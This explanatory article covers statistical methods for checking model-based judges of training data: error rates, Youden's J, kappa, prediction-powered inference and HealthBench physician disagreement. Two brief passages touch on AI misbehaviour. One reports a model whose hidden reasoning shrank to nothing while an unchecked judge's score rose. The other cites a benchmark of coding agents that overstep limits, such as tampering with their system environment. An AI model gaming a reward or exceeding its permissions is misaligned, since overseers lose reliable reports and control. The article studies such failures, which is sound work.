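# Checking model-based judges of training data: calibration sets, judge disagreement and judge audits

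## How a model-based judge supervises training data, and three ways to check it

A model-based judge is a language model that scores or accepts text, most often text that another language model wrote. Developers rely on judges because a modern chatbot learns from more examples than people could read. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from about 2.15 million prompts with answers in one stage of its training. The next stage used about 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Language models wrote much of that material, and judges helped to choose it. The next model may learn the errors a judge makes on training data, whereas errors in an evaluation just make the reported results wrong.

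In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method based on a written set of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes two phases. The model first critiques and revises its own answers. Reinforcement learning then trains it further, using AI feedback instead of human feedback to pick the more harmless output. An influential test of language models as judges followed in 2023. *CASTLE* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on open-ended tasks, but also that judges favoured text from models built like themselves. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method is still used. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, lists rankings of possible responses among the training data that Claude produces for future versions.

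### Three jobs and one bad answer

Judges filter generated examples, choose the better of two answers, and give the reward in reinforcement learning. One invented example can illustrate all three uses. Someone asks why the Moon always shows Earth the same face, and a language model replies with three fluent paragraphs whose main claim, that the Moon does not rotate, is false. The Moon shows the same face because it rotates once per orbit.

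When the judge works as a filter, it receives the question and the answer and returns a verdict, and the developer trains a model to imitate the accepted answers. If the judge accepts the Moon answer, the model is trained on a falsehood. A filter can remove a large share of the data. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a judge kept 2,871 generated records of AI agents at work and rejected 1,542. Mistaken rejections are harder to notice than mistaken acceptances. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) observes that rejection is usually final in the common software for building synthetic datasets, so a good answer that the judge rejects is lost.

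A judge that compares answers gets the Moon answer alongside another answer, perhaps two plain sentences with the physics right. The one it prefers becomes the "chosen" answer and the other becomes the "rejected" one. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A wrong verdict therefore pulls the model towards the false answer and away from the true one.

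Length is one plausible cause of such a verdict. The Olmo 3 team found that judges tend to prefer longer responses, and in its chat data it limited the length gap within a pair to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team also changed how it built pairs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation's method, in which GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. For Olmo 3, a newer judge and an updated set of answer-writing models brought no gain, probably because most of the answers were now good and those in each pair differed little in quality. So the team added answers from weak models and used the worst one as the rejected answer.

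Some pipelines require the judge to pick one of two answers. The prompt in *PADMÉ* (2026) tells the judge to name A or B "even if the choice is close". The pipeline shuffles the order of the answers and keeps a pair only when two judges both match the label that follows from how the pair was built. A forced choice doesn't show whether the judge was unsure, so evidence of doubt has to come from elsewhere, such as a second judge.

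In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the model being trained, called the policy, and the judge's score is the reward. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot check an explanation of the Moon. Olmo 3's training used another open model, Qwen3 32B, to score each open-ended answer between 0 and 1. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) breaks the score into parts. A model writes a list of criteria, the judge marks each as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted average of the marks. Suppose the criteria for the Moon question are "addresses the question" (weight 1), "uses plain language" (weight 1) and "explains the rotation correctly" (weight 2). The false answer meets only the first two, so it should score 2 out of 4, or 0.5. A judge that wrongly marks the last criterion as met gives it a score of 1.

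The effect of that 1 depends on the policy's other answers. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and training rewards each one relative to the group. If the judge scores four answers 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, subtracting the mean of 0.5 leaves "advantages" of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage, here the false Moon answer, more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, but Olmo 3 omits that step because it inflates the advantages on questions that are much too easy or too hard. The group's mean replaces the separate "critic" model that older methods train to estimate how much reward to expect. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points out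 that the training signal vanishes when the answers are all alike, and Olmo 3 discards groups whose rewards are identical. A judge that added 0.1 to every score would do no harm, because every advantage would stay the same, but errors that favour some answers in a group over others do cause harm.

A judge also cannot check anything outside its input. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages and a judge whose input left out the policy's hidden reasoning. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its mean length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. They had compared this judge only with labels from other models, not with the preferences of human speakers.

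### Truth against verdict

Once someone knows the truth about an item, an accept-or-reject verdict on it falls into one of four cells. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give results for two judges of safety violations on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Treat the judges as filters that should keep the other 917, and Judge A did this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
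|---|---|---|
| Truly good (917) | 784 | 133 |
| Truly bad (83) | 20 | 63 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that the judge accepts, here 784 of 917, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of truly bad items that it rejects, 63 of 83, or 0.76. The false-positive rate is the share of truly bad items that get in, 20 of 83, or 0.24. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate: 0.61. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a judge no better than chance has 0. A negative J means that the verdicts would do better reversed. (Collot and colleagues count a violation as the "positive" case, the other way round from a filter, but J comes out the same.)

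The counts for Judge B, and for an imaginary judge that accepts everything, show why J is worth the trouble:

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Verdicts correct | Bad items among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 84.7% | 20 of 804 |
| Judge B | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 89.5% | 36 of 884 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 91.7% | 83 of 1,000 |

The judge that does nothing has the highest plain accuracy, but J reverses the ranking. J weighs both kinds of error equally, so a developer with few good examples to spare might still prefer Judge B, which discards 69 good examples, to Judge A, which discards 133. Collot and colleagues recommend J for the narrower purpose of choosing a judge to compare models. In their 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by a rescaled J identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for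 choosing by accuracy. They also advise using J to set the cut, the score above which a verdict counts as acceptance, and doing so on labelled items that are not later used to measure the judge.

A judge shrinks real differences between batches by the factor J. If one batch of answers contains 10 percentage points more good items than another, Judge A's acceptance rates for the two will differ by only about 6 points. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) show that J also scales the learning signal in reinforcement learning when a judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. They report one language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J is about 0.5, so it would remove about half the learning signal if its errors met that condition.

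### Agreement and chance

Often there is no settled truth, only two sets of labels, and people report how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters any two raters who both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random.

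If a person and a judge each accept 94 of 100 answers, and they both accept 89 and both reject 1, they agree 90% of the time. Chance alone would give 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.11. The low kappa is fair because the judge rejected just one of the six answers that the person rejected. Real data can show a similar pattern. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared which stages the failures of AI product recommendations from two providers' models fell into, and found 95.1% agreement. About 96% of each provider's failures fell into the same single stage, so chance alone would give 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29.

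Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the mix of good and bad items. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 has a kappa against the truth of 0.75 on a sample that is half good and half bad, but only 0.36 on a sample that is 98% good. J is 0.75 on both. In an extreme case from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa with human annotators of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 on tampering with the system environment, where violations were sparse. The paper attributes this to the "prevalence paradox" that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. That is probably right, but a useless judge would also get a kappa near zero on such data, and distinguishing the two explanations requires more bad items.

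Krippendorff's alpha is the counterpart of kappa for more than two raters. It compares the disagreement across the whole group with the disagreement expected by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses alpha for a panel of safety judges and also reports raw agreement, because lopsided labels can deflate alpha as well as kappa.

### Two meanings of calibration

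A calibration set is a collection of items with both a trusted human label and the judge's verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those estimates to correct the judge's pass rate, which is biased whenever the judge is imperfect. Collot and colleagues call much the same thing a golden set.

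Calibration can also mean that a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. A judge that is right 95% of the time but always reports 70% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. Calibration matters when a filter uses the reported confidence. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), several models vote on whether each generated example is safe, and the pipeline deletes an example when their consensus contradicts its label with confidence above a threshold. If the judges overstated their confidence, the pipeline would delete correctly labelled examples.

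### Three questions about a judge

A calibration set measures how often the judge is wrong and can also show the direction of its errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point lists of claims. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines, which a developer could rewrite, accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Statistics that need no labels save money, but Zhu shows that they can mislead. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on error-free ones, because it mostly described the set of answers.

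A developer can't tell from an error rate which accepted items are bad. Finding them requires knowing where the judge is unsure, and disagreement with a second judge is an easy way to estimate this. The second judge can go over the whole dataset, and a stronger judge or a person can review the items on which the two disagree. This method misses mistakes that the judges share. For example, two judges that both overrate fluent prose will agree on the Moon answer, so it won't be flagged for review.

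A judge audit tests what influences the judge's verdicts. The auditor changes something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, or inserts a known bad answer, and records how the verdict changes. This often needs no new human labels, because the auditor knows beforehand what a sound judge would do. Asking the judge the same question again cannot replace an audit, because a biased judge can be consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a judge that always picks the answer in position A has perfect consistency between runs and the largest possible position bias. Swapping the two answers would expose that bias. For the Moon question, an auditor could insert the sentence "the Moon does not rotate" into correct answers of different lengths and count how often the score drops.

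## Estimating a data filter's errors from a human-labelled sample

Two pipelines from autumn 2026 show how developers check a data filter. The one in *From Procedures to Permissions* makes training data that teaches an AI agent which files and tools its helper agents should have. The language model GLM-5.2 generated the tasks, carried them out and judged the 4,413 resulting records. A record passed if the finished work was correct, the helpers stayed within their permissions, the agent really used the skill in question and the record read like normal problem-solving. GLM-5.2 kept 2,871 records (65%). The most common fault was wrong or incomplete work, with 895 cases. To check these judgments, the team drew 100 records at random from the unfiltered set and had a second model, GPT-6 Sol, judge them using the same instructions. The two models gave the same overall verdict on 91 of them.

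Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, checked a filter against expert judgments. The filter cleaned test questions rather than training data, but it worked the same way as a training-data filter. It was applied to question-answer pairs about two IBM technical manuals, where some questions were incomplete or made no sense without the page they came from. Llama 3.1 70B rated every pair from 1 to 10, and the team kept only those rated 10. That cut the pairs from 425 to 313 for one manual and from 2,269 to 1,554 for the other. Experts also reviewed 50 pairs from each manual, with three experts per pair, and found 24 of the 100 ill-formed. The filter had removed about 71% of those, which must mean 17 of the 24.

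### What the two checks measure

Agreement on 91 of 100 records is well above chance. If both judges passed 65% of the sample, they would agree by chance on 54.5% of it (0.65² + 0.35²), and Cohen's kappa would be (0.91 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.80. The assumed 65% is GLM-5.2's pass rate on the full dataset, and GPT-6 Sol's could differ. Because the sample has only 100 records, the agreement rate on the full dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

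So replacing one judge with the other would change few verdicts, and the team describes the comparison as a measure of sensitivity to the choice of judge. The comparison is much weaker evidence that either judge is right. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of the nine disputed records, so the two error rates must add up to at least 9%. But the judges' agreement doesn't put a useful upper limit on either rate. If both judges accepted the same 20 records in which the finished work was subtly wrong, they would still agree on 91 records, and each would be wrong on between 20 and 29.

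The same paper has better evidence that the filter does something useful. Models trained on the judge's selection did better than models trained on a random selection of the records, so the verdicts carry some information about quality, though this comparison doesn't measure how much.

The human check in *DKL* measures only one kind of error. The filter removed 71% of the ill-formed pairs, which is its specificity, but the sample contained only 24 such pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. *DKL* doesn't report how many sound pairs the filter removed, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. In a typical hundred pairs, 24 were ill-formed and 76 were sound. Averaged over the two manuals, the filter removed 29% of the pairs, so from that hundred it would have removed about 17 ill-formed pairs and 12 sound ones. It therefore kept about 64 of the 76 sound pairs,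 which gives a sensitivity of about 0.84, and cut the share of ill-formed pairs from 24% to roughly 10%.

### From the pass rate to the share of good items

That estimate used the fact that a filter's pass rate depends on both of its error rates. Write $\theta$ for the share of items that are truly good, $q_1$ for the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ for its specificity. Accepted items are either good ones that the judge rightly accepts or bad ones that it wrongly accepts, so the pass rate $p$ is

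$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected share of good items:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's J. Lee and colleagues take the formula from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The developer calculates $p$ from the filter's verdicts and estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the calibration set. These calculations assume that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful where experts disagree.

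Take 10,000 generated items, of which 60% are good, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Truly bad | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The developer sees only the bottom row. The pass rate of 66% overstates the share of good items by 6 percentage points, and the formula gives the true share: (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60. This judge's raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the items are good and too low when more than 75% are.

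The correction only estimates a proportion. After all the arithmetic, the 6,600 accepted items still include the same 1,200 unidentified bad ones, and the 600 good ones are still in the bin. What the developer has gained is a basis for decisions about the batch, such as whether to rewrite the judge's prompt, raise the cut or throw the whole lot away. (How much damage the 1,200 would do in training is a separate matter, and it depends a good deal on whether they share a fault.)

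The formula also shows how little a pass rate means without error rates. These three imaginary judges would all have passed 2,871 of the 4,413 agent records:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Good share of all records | Bad share of the kept records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 65% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 58% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 38% | 48% |

A second judge with similar errors would agree with any of them most of the time. A human-labelled sample of a few hundred records would easily distinguish the first row from the last.

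### The interval, and how to divide the labels

The corrected share is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity behind it. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of items the judge has scored, $m_0$ is the number of human-labelled bad items and $m_1$ the number of human-labelled good ones. The first term on top is the uncertainty in the pass rate. The next two come from not knowing the specificity and the sensitivity exactly. Dividing by the square of J then inflates the lot, so a weak judge makes for a very wide interval.

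With 100 labels of each type, the three terms in the example are 0.000022, 0.000336 and 0.000324. Their sum divided by 0.36 is about 0.0019. Multiplying the square root, 0.0435, by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±8.5 points, from 51.5% to 68.5%. That is wide for a check that used at least 200 human labels. Judging another million items would barely narrow it, since the pass-rate term contributes only 3% of the variance. Halving the interval would take about four times as many labels.

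Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted interval. It adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each group of labels, which shifts the centre a little and makes the interval more reliable when the groups are small. In the example it runs from 51.6% to 69.1%. They simulated a judge with these error rates 10,000 times, with 1,000 items to judge and 200 labels, and their intervals contained the true share close to 95% of the time. Intervals built on the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true share.

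The labels need not be half good and half bad. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of them, on the assumption that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

In the example, the rule assigns 94 labels to bad items and 106 to good ones, which is close to an even split, so it gains little. The rule helps more when one type is much more common. If 95% of the items were good, the same judge would pass 87% of all items, and the rule would assign 159 of the 200 labels to good items and 41 to bad ones. The interval would shrink from ±9.4 points to ±7.6. Because most items in such a dataset are good, an error in the estimated sensitivity changes the pass rate far more than an equal error in the specificity. The rule needs rough error rates to start from, so the paper suggests a pilot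 of about ten labels of each type.

Nobody knows whether an item is good until someone has labelled it, so finding 100 bad items in data that is 60% good means labelling about 250 random ones. To estimate the filter's sensitivity and specificity, the sample has to come from the data as it was before filtering. Labels on 200 random accepted items, which are the data the model will learn from, would give a decent estimate of the share of them that is bad (18% ± 5 points in the example), but they can't reveal the 600 good items that the filter rejected.

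### Whether to correct the judge or ignore it

If people are going to label 200 random items anyway, the developer could report the share they call good. In the example, that estimate has an interval of ±6.8 points, which is narrower than the interval for the corrected pass rate, even though the corrected rate also uses the judge's 10,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can beat human labels alone. Even then, it does so only when the share of good items is not too near 0 or 1. They assessed seven recent judges by this standard using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than most. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

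It seems odd that adding information should make an estimate worse. The reason is that the correction wastes some of what the labels contain. It uses them only to learn how the judge errs and ignores the plain fact that 60% of the labelled sample was good. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that fact. It starts from the judge's pass rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample:

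$$\hat\theta = p - (\text{judge's pass rate on the labelled items} - \text{human pass rate on the same items})$$

If the judge accepts 66% of the labelled items and people accept 60%, the method takes 6 points off the judge's pass rate on everything else. It never divides by J. A refined version called PPI++ also chooses how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human pass rate on the labelled items} + \lambda\,(p - \text{judge's pass rate on the labelled items})$$

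With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the same as in the basic method. The best value in the example is about 0.63. The best $\lambda$ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate, which then relies on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples the basic method always has a lower variance than the corrected pass rate, unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for accept-or-reject verdicts the best-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. Their variance formulas give these results for the running example, with 200 labels on randomly chosen items:

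| Method | 95% interval for the share of good items |
|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | ±8.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 points |

To apply the optimal method to a data filter, the developer estimates the share of good items in the accepted pile (82% in the example) and in the rejected pile (18%), then averages the two, weighting each by the size of its pile. The share in the accepted pile matters most for training.

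The gap is larger with real judges and fewer labels. Chen and colleagues used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes (40 to 50 of them) as the calibration set and hid the rest. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from the corrected pass rate were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Using the judges' verdicts without correction was worse than either method. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the resulting interval never contained the true win rate.

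Lee and colleagues accept that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older formula, the corrected pass rate. They defend the older formula because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it doesn't need the labelled sample to have the same mix of good and bad items as the data being corrected. It needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both.

Suppose the labels come from an earlier batch that was 75% good, and the new batch is 60% good. On the earlier batch, the judge's two kinds of error cancelled, so its pass rate was also 75%. Prediction-powered inference therefore subtracts nothing from the new batch's raw pass rate of 66%, which is 6 points too high. PPI++ gives more weight to the old human labels and does worse, at about 70%. The corrected pass rate is the true 60%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both batches.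 Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of good items ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data and stayed at 50% in the new data.

This matters when running a filter, because batches of generated data vary in quality and fresh labels cost money. PPI++ is the better choice when the labels come from the batch itself. The corrected pass rate is for old labels, and it can be trusted only if the judge errs at the same rates on the new data.

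### Why a new generator needs new labels

A judge can be better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. Suppose the developer in the running example switches to a new generator. The share of good items falls from 60% to 50%, but the bad items are more plausible, and the judge's specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The pass rate is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, up from 66%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or about 67%, so the developer's estimate of the share of good items rises by 7 points although the true share has fallen by 10.

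The correction enlarges the gap between the expected and actual pass rates here. With the old error rates, data that is half good should have a pass rate of 60%, but the actual rate is 70%. Dividing that 10-point gap by a J of 0.6 produces an error of nearly 17 points in the estimated share of good data. With a J of 0.3, the error would be 33 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. The study had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. On the biology questions the judges' J depended heavily on whose answers they were marking. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. For Gemma 4 it was 0.53 and 0.18. Gemma 3 was in truth 4.8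 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of that difference, with 95% intervals, were as follows:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected, one shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, a calibration set per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
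| PPI++, a calibration set per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The judge's raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with labels shared across the models widens that model's lead. Using separate labels for each model removes this false confidence, but the older formula then gives intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranks the right model first but overestimates its lead. No formula can adequately correct the verdicts of a judge this inaccurate on one model's answers.

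Fiedler also shows that PPI++ with labels from a different model is unbiased only if $\lambda$ equals 1/J, and at that value it becomes the corrected pass rate. The choice of formula therefore matters less here than it seems, and any method that uses another model's labels in this way magnifies a change in the judge's behaviour by a factor of 1/J.

Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each generator and checking that the difference is close to zero before sharing any labels. This check is sensible but weak. With 100 labels of each type per generator and a judge like the one in the example, the 95% interval for the difference in J is about ±0.15, so the check can miss fairly large changes. J can also stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change. If sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and specificity rose from 0.7 to 0.8, J would still be 0.6, but correcting with the old calibration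 set would give an estimate of 43% good items when the true share was 60%. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In Fiedler's mathematics questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero for both judges, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Correction with shared labels still made Gemma 3 look worse by 9 points under one judge and 6 under the other, with intervals that excluded a tie.

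The check requires human labels on the new generator's output, so most of the hoped-for reduction in labelling is lost. Once those labels exist, PPI++ can use them directly. In practice, a new generator needs a new calibration set. The same applies to any large change in its prompts or subject matter, which can also change what its bad items look like. A new judge takes much less work, because the developer can measure its error rates by running it on the items that people have already labelled.

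### How many labels a judge can save

If every generator needs its own labels, it matters how far the judge's verdicts can reduce their number. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the best possible saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth at most

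$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.385 and the factor is 1.63, so 200 labels and the judge do the work of about 325 labels alone.

Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they are judging. If the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. For a data filter, the upper limit on accuracy means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad items, which limits its value for counting them.

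The example doesn't meet this condition, because the judge is right on 82% of items and only 60% of them are good. The theorem therefore allows a larger saving, but the actual factor is only 1.63. The same judge becomes less useful for this purpose as the generator improves. If 90% of the generator's items are good, the judge is right on 88%, the condition holds and the factor drops to 1.32. Even a judge that caught every bad item in that data while rejecting one good item in nine would reach only 1.8.

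A judge with a high agreement rate may not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of the data is good, a judge that rejected a random tenth of it would agree with people 82% of the time and report the right share of good items. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the human labels, so adding them to those labels would not improve the estimate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

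They also measured the best possible factor on two benchmarks, with the strong models of 2024 as judges. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when those models judged Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than they were. The models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. The cap could be higher on a task where judging is much easier than doing, so that the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the generator. If it makes half as many, the cap rises from 2 to 4. The factor also rose in every case when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but it stayed below 2 for models about as good as the judge or better.

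The theorem also covers only unbiased methods, meaning those that are right on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives up this property. Its constrained maximum likelihood method finds the good share, sensitivity and specificity that best explain both the human labels and the judge's verdicts, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within limits set from the human labels. If the judge accepted 90 of 100 labelled good items, the method would keep the judge's sensitivity estimate between about 0.86 and 0.93.

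Those limits are 75% intervals, so each has roughly a one-in-four chance of excluding the true rate, and when that happens the estimate is biased. But the estimate also varies less from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of methods that treat all items alike, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. A version that handles items separately according to the judge's confidence does better, with up to about 30% less error than the strongest competing method, equivalent to some 40% more labels. The gains are largest when labels are scarcest. That makes the method attractive for a first look at a new generator, but it still needs labels from that generator, because it too assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same model.

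## Validating a medical judge when physicians disagree

The corrections in the previous section treat the human label as the truth. This assumption is hard to defend in medicine, where two physicians often reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. The best-documented case is HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from the user. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric that lists criteria and their points. Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance might earn 9 points, and advising a breastfeeding mother to drink more caffeine might lose 9. *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), describes the scoring. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the sum of the points for met criteria divided by the total positive points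 available. If a rubric offers 20 positive points and an answer meets criteria worth 9, 5 and −4, it scores 10 out of 20, or 0.5.

OpenAI's original judge was GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting dataset, which has 29,511 items from 3,671 conversations. Each item consists of one answer and one criterion. Two to five physicians labelled each item, and 94% of items have exactly two labels.

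### Macro F1 and the human baseline

The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would be right 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. For each verdict $c$, "met" or "not met", the F1 score is

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

Here $TP_c$ counts the times the judge and the physician both gave verdict $c$, $FP_c$ the times only the judge gave it, and $FN_c$ the times only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that always returns "met" has an F1 of 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.435.

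For a human baseline, each physician takes a turn as the judge and is compared with the other physicians who labelled the same item. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's check. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to train fully open medical models, repeated the check with the open model Gemma-4-31B. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672, so on this measure Gemma predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician does.

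### What matching a physician proves

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items, and the scoring gives a model judge an advantage on those items. When two physicians disagree, both lose the point. The model must agree with one of them, so it loses only half a point.

Suppose that every item had exactly two labels. A physician would then contradict the other label 22.5% of the time, but a model that never went against an agreed verdict would contradict only 11.25% of labels. It could therefore also contradict *both* physicians on 11.25% of items and still tie with them, provided it marked about as many criteria as met. That is one in seven of the items on which the physicians agreed. The same arithmetic implies that GPT-4.1 went against about 12% of the agreed verdicts and Gemma about 13%. (The two-label simplification gives the physicians a macro F1 of 0.68, close to the real 0.672.)

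These contradictions need not be mistakes. If 45% of the items were toss-ups, the physicians would split on half of them and agree on the other half by chance. A judge that got every clear item right would still contradict one in seven of the verdicts they agreed on. Two labels per item aren't enough to distinguish this judge from one that gets clear items wrong. It would help to collect more labels per item or to show physicians the same item twice, which Borgohain and Mariathas recommend but nobody did for HealthBench.

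It is also unclear how far disagreement limits a judge's score. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mostly reflects a limit set by the physicians' disagreement rather than a weakness of the model. Under the two-label simplification, the highest possible score is about 0.86, for a judge that matches every agreed verdict and returns "not met" on every split. But no judge could predict which toss-ups the physicians would agree on, so if 45% of items really were toss-ups, the practical limit would be about 0.75. GPT-4.1's score is close to that practical limit but well below 0.86.

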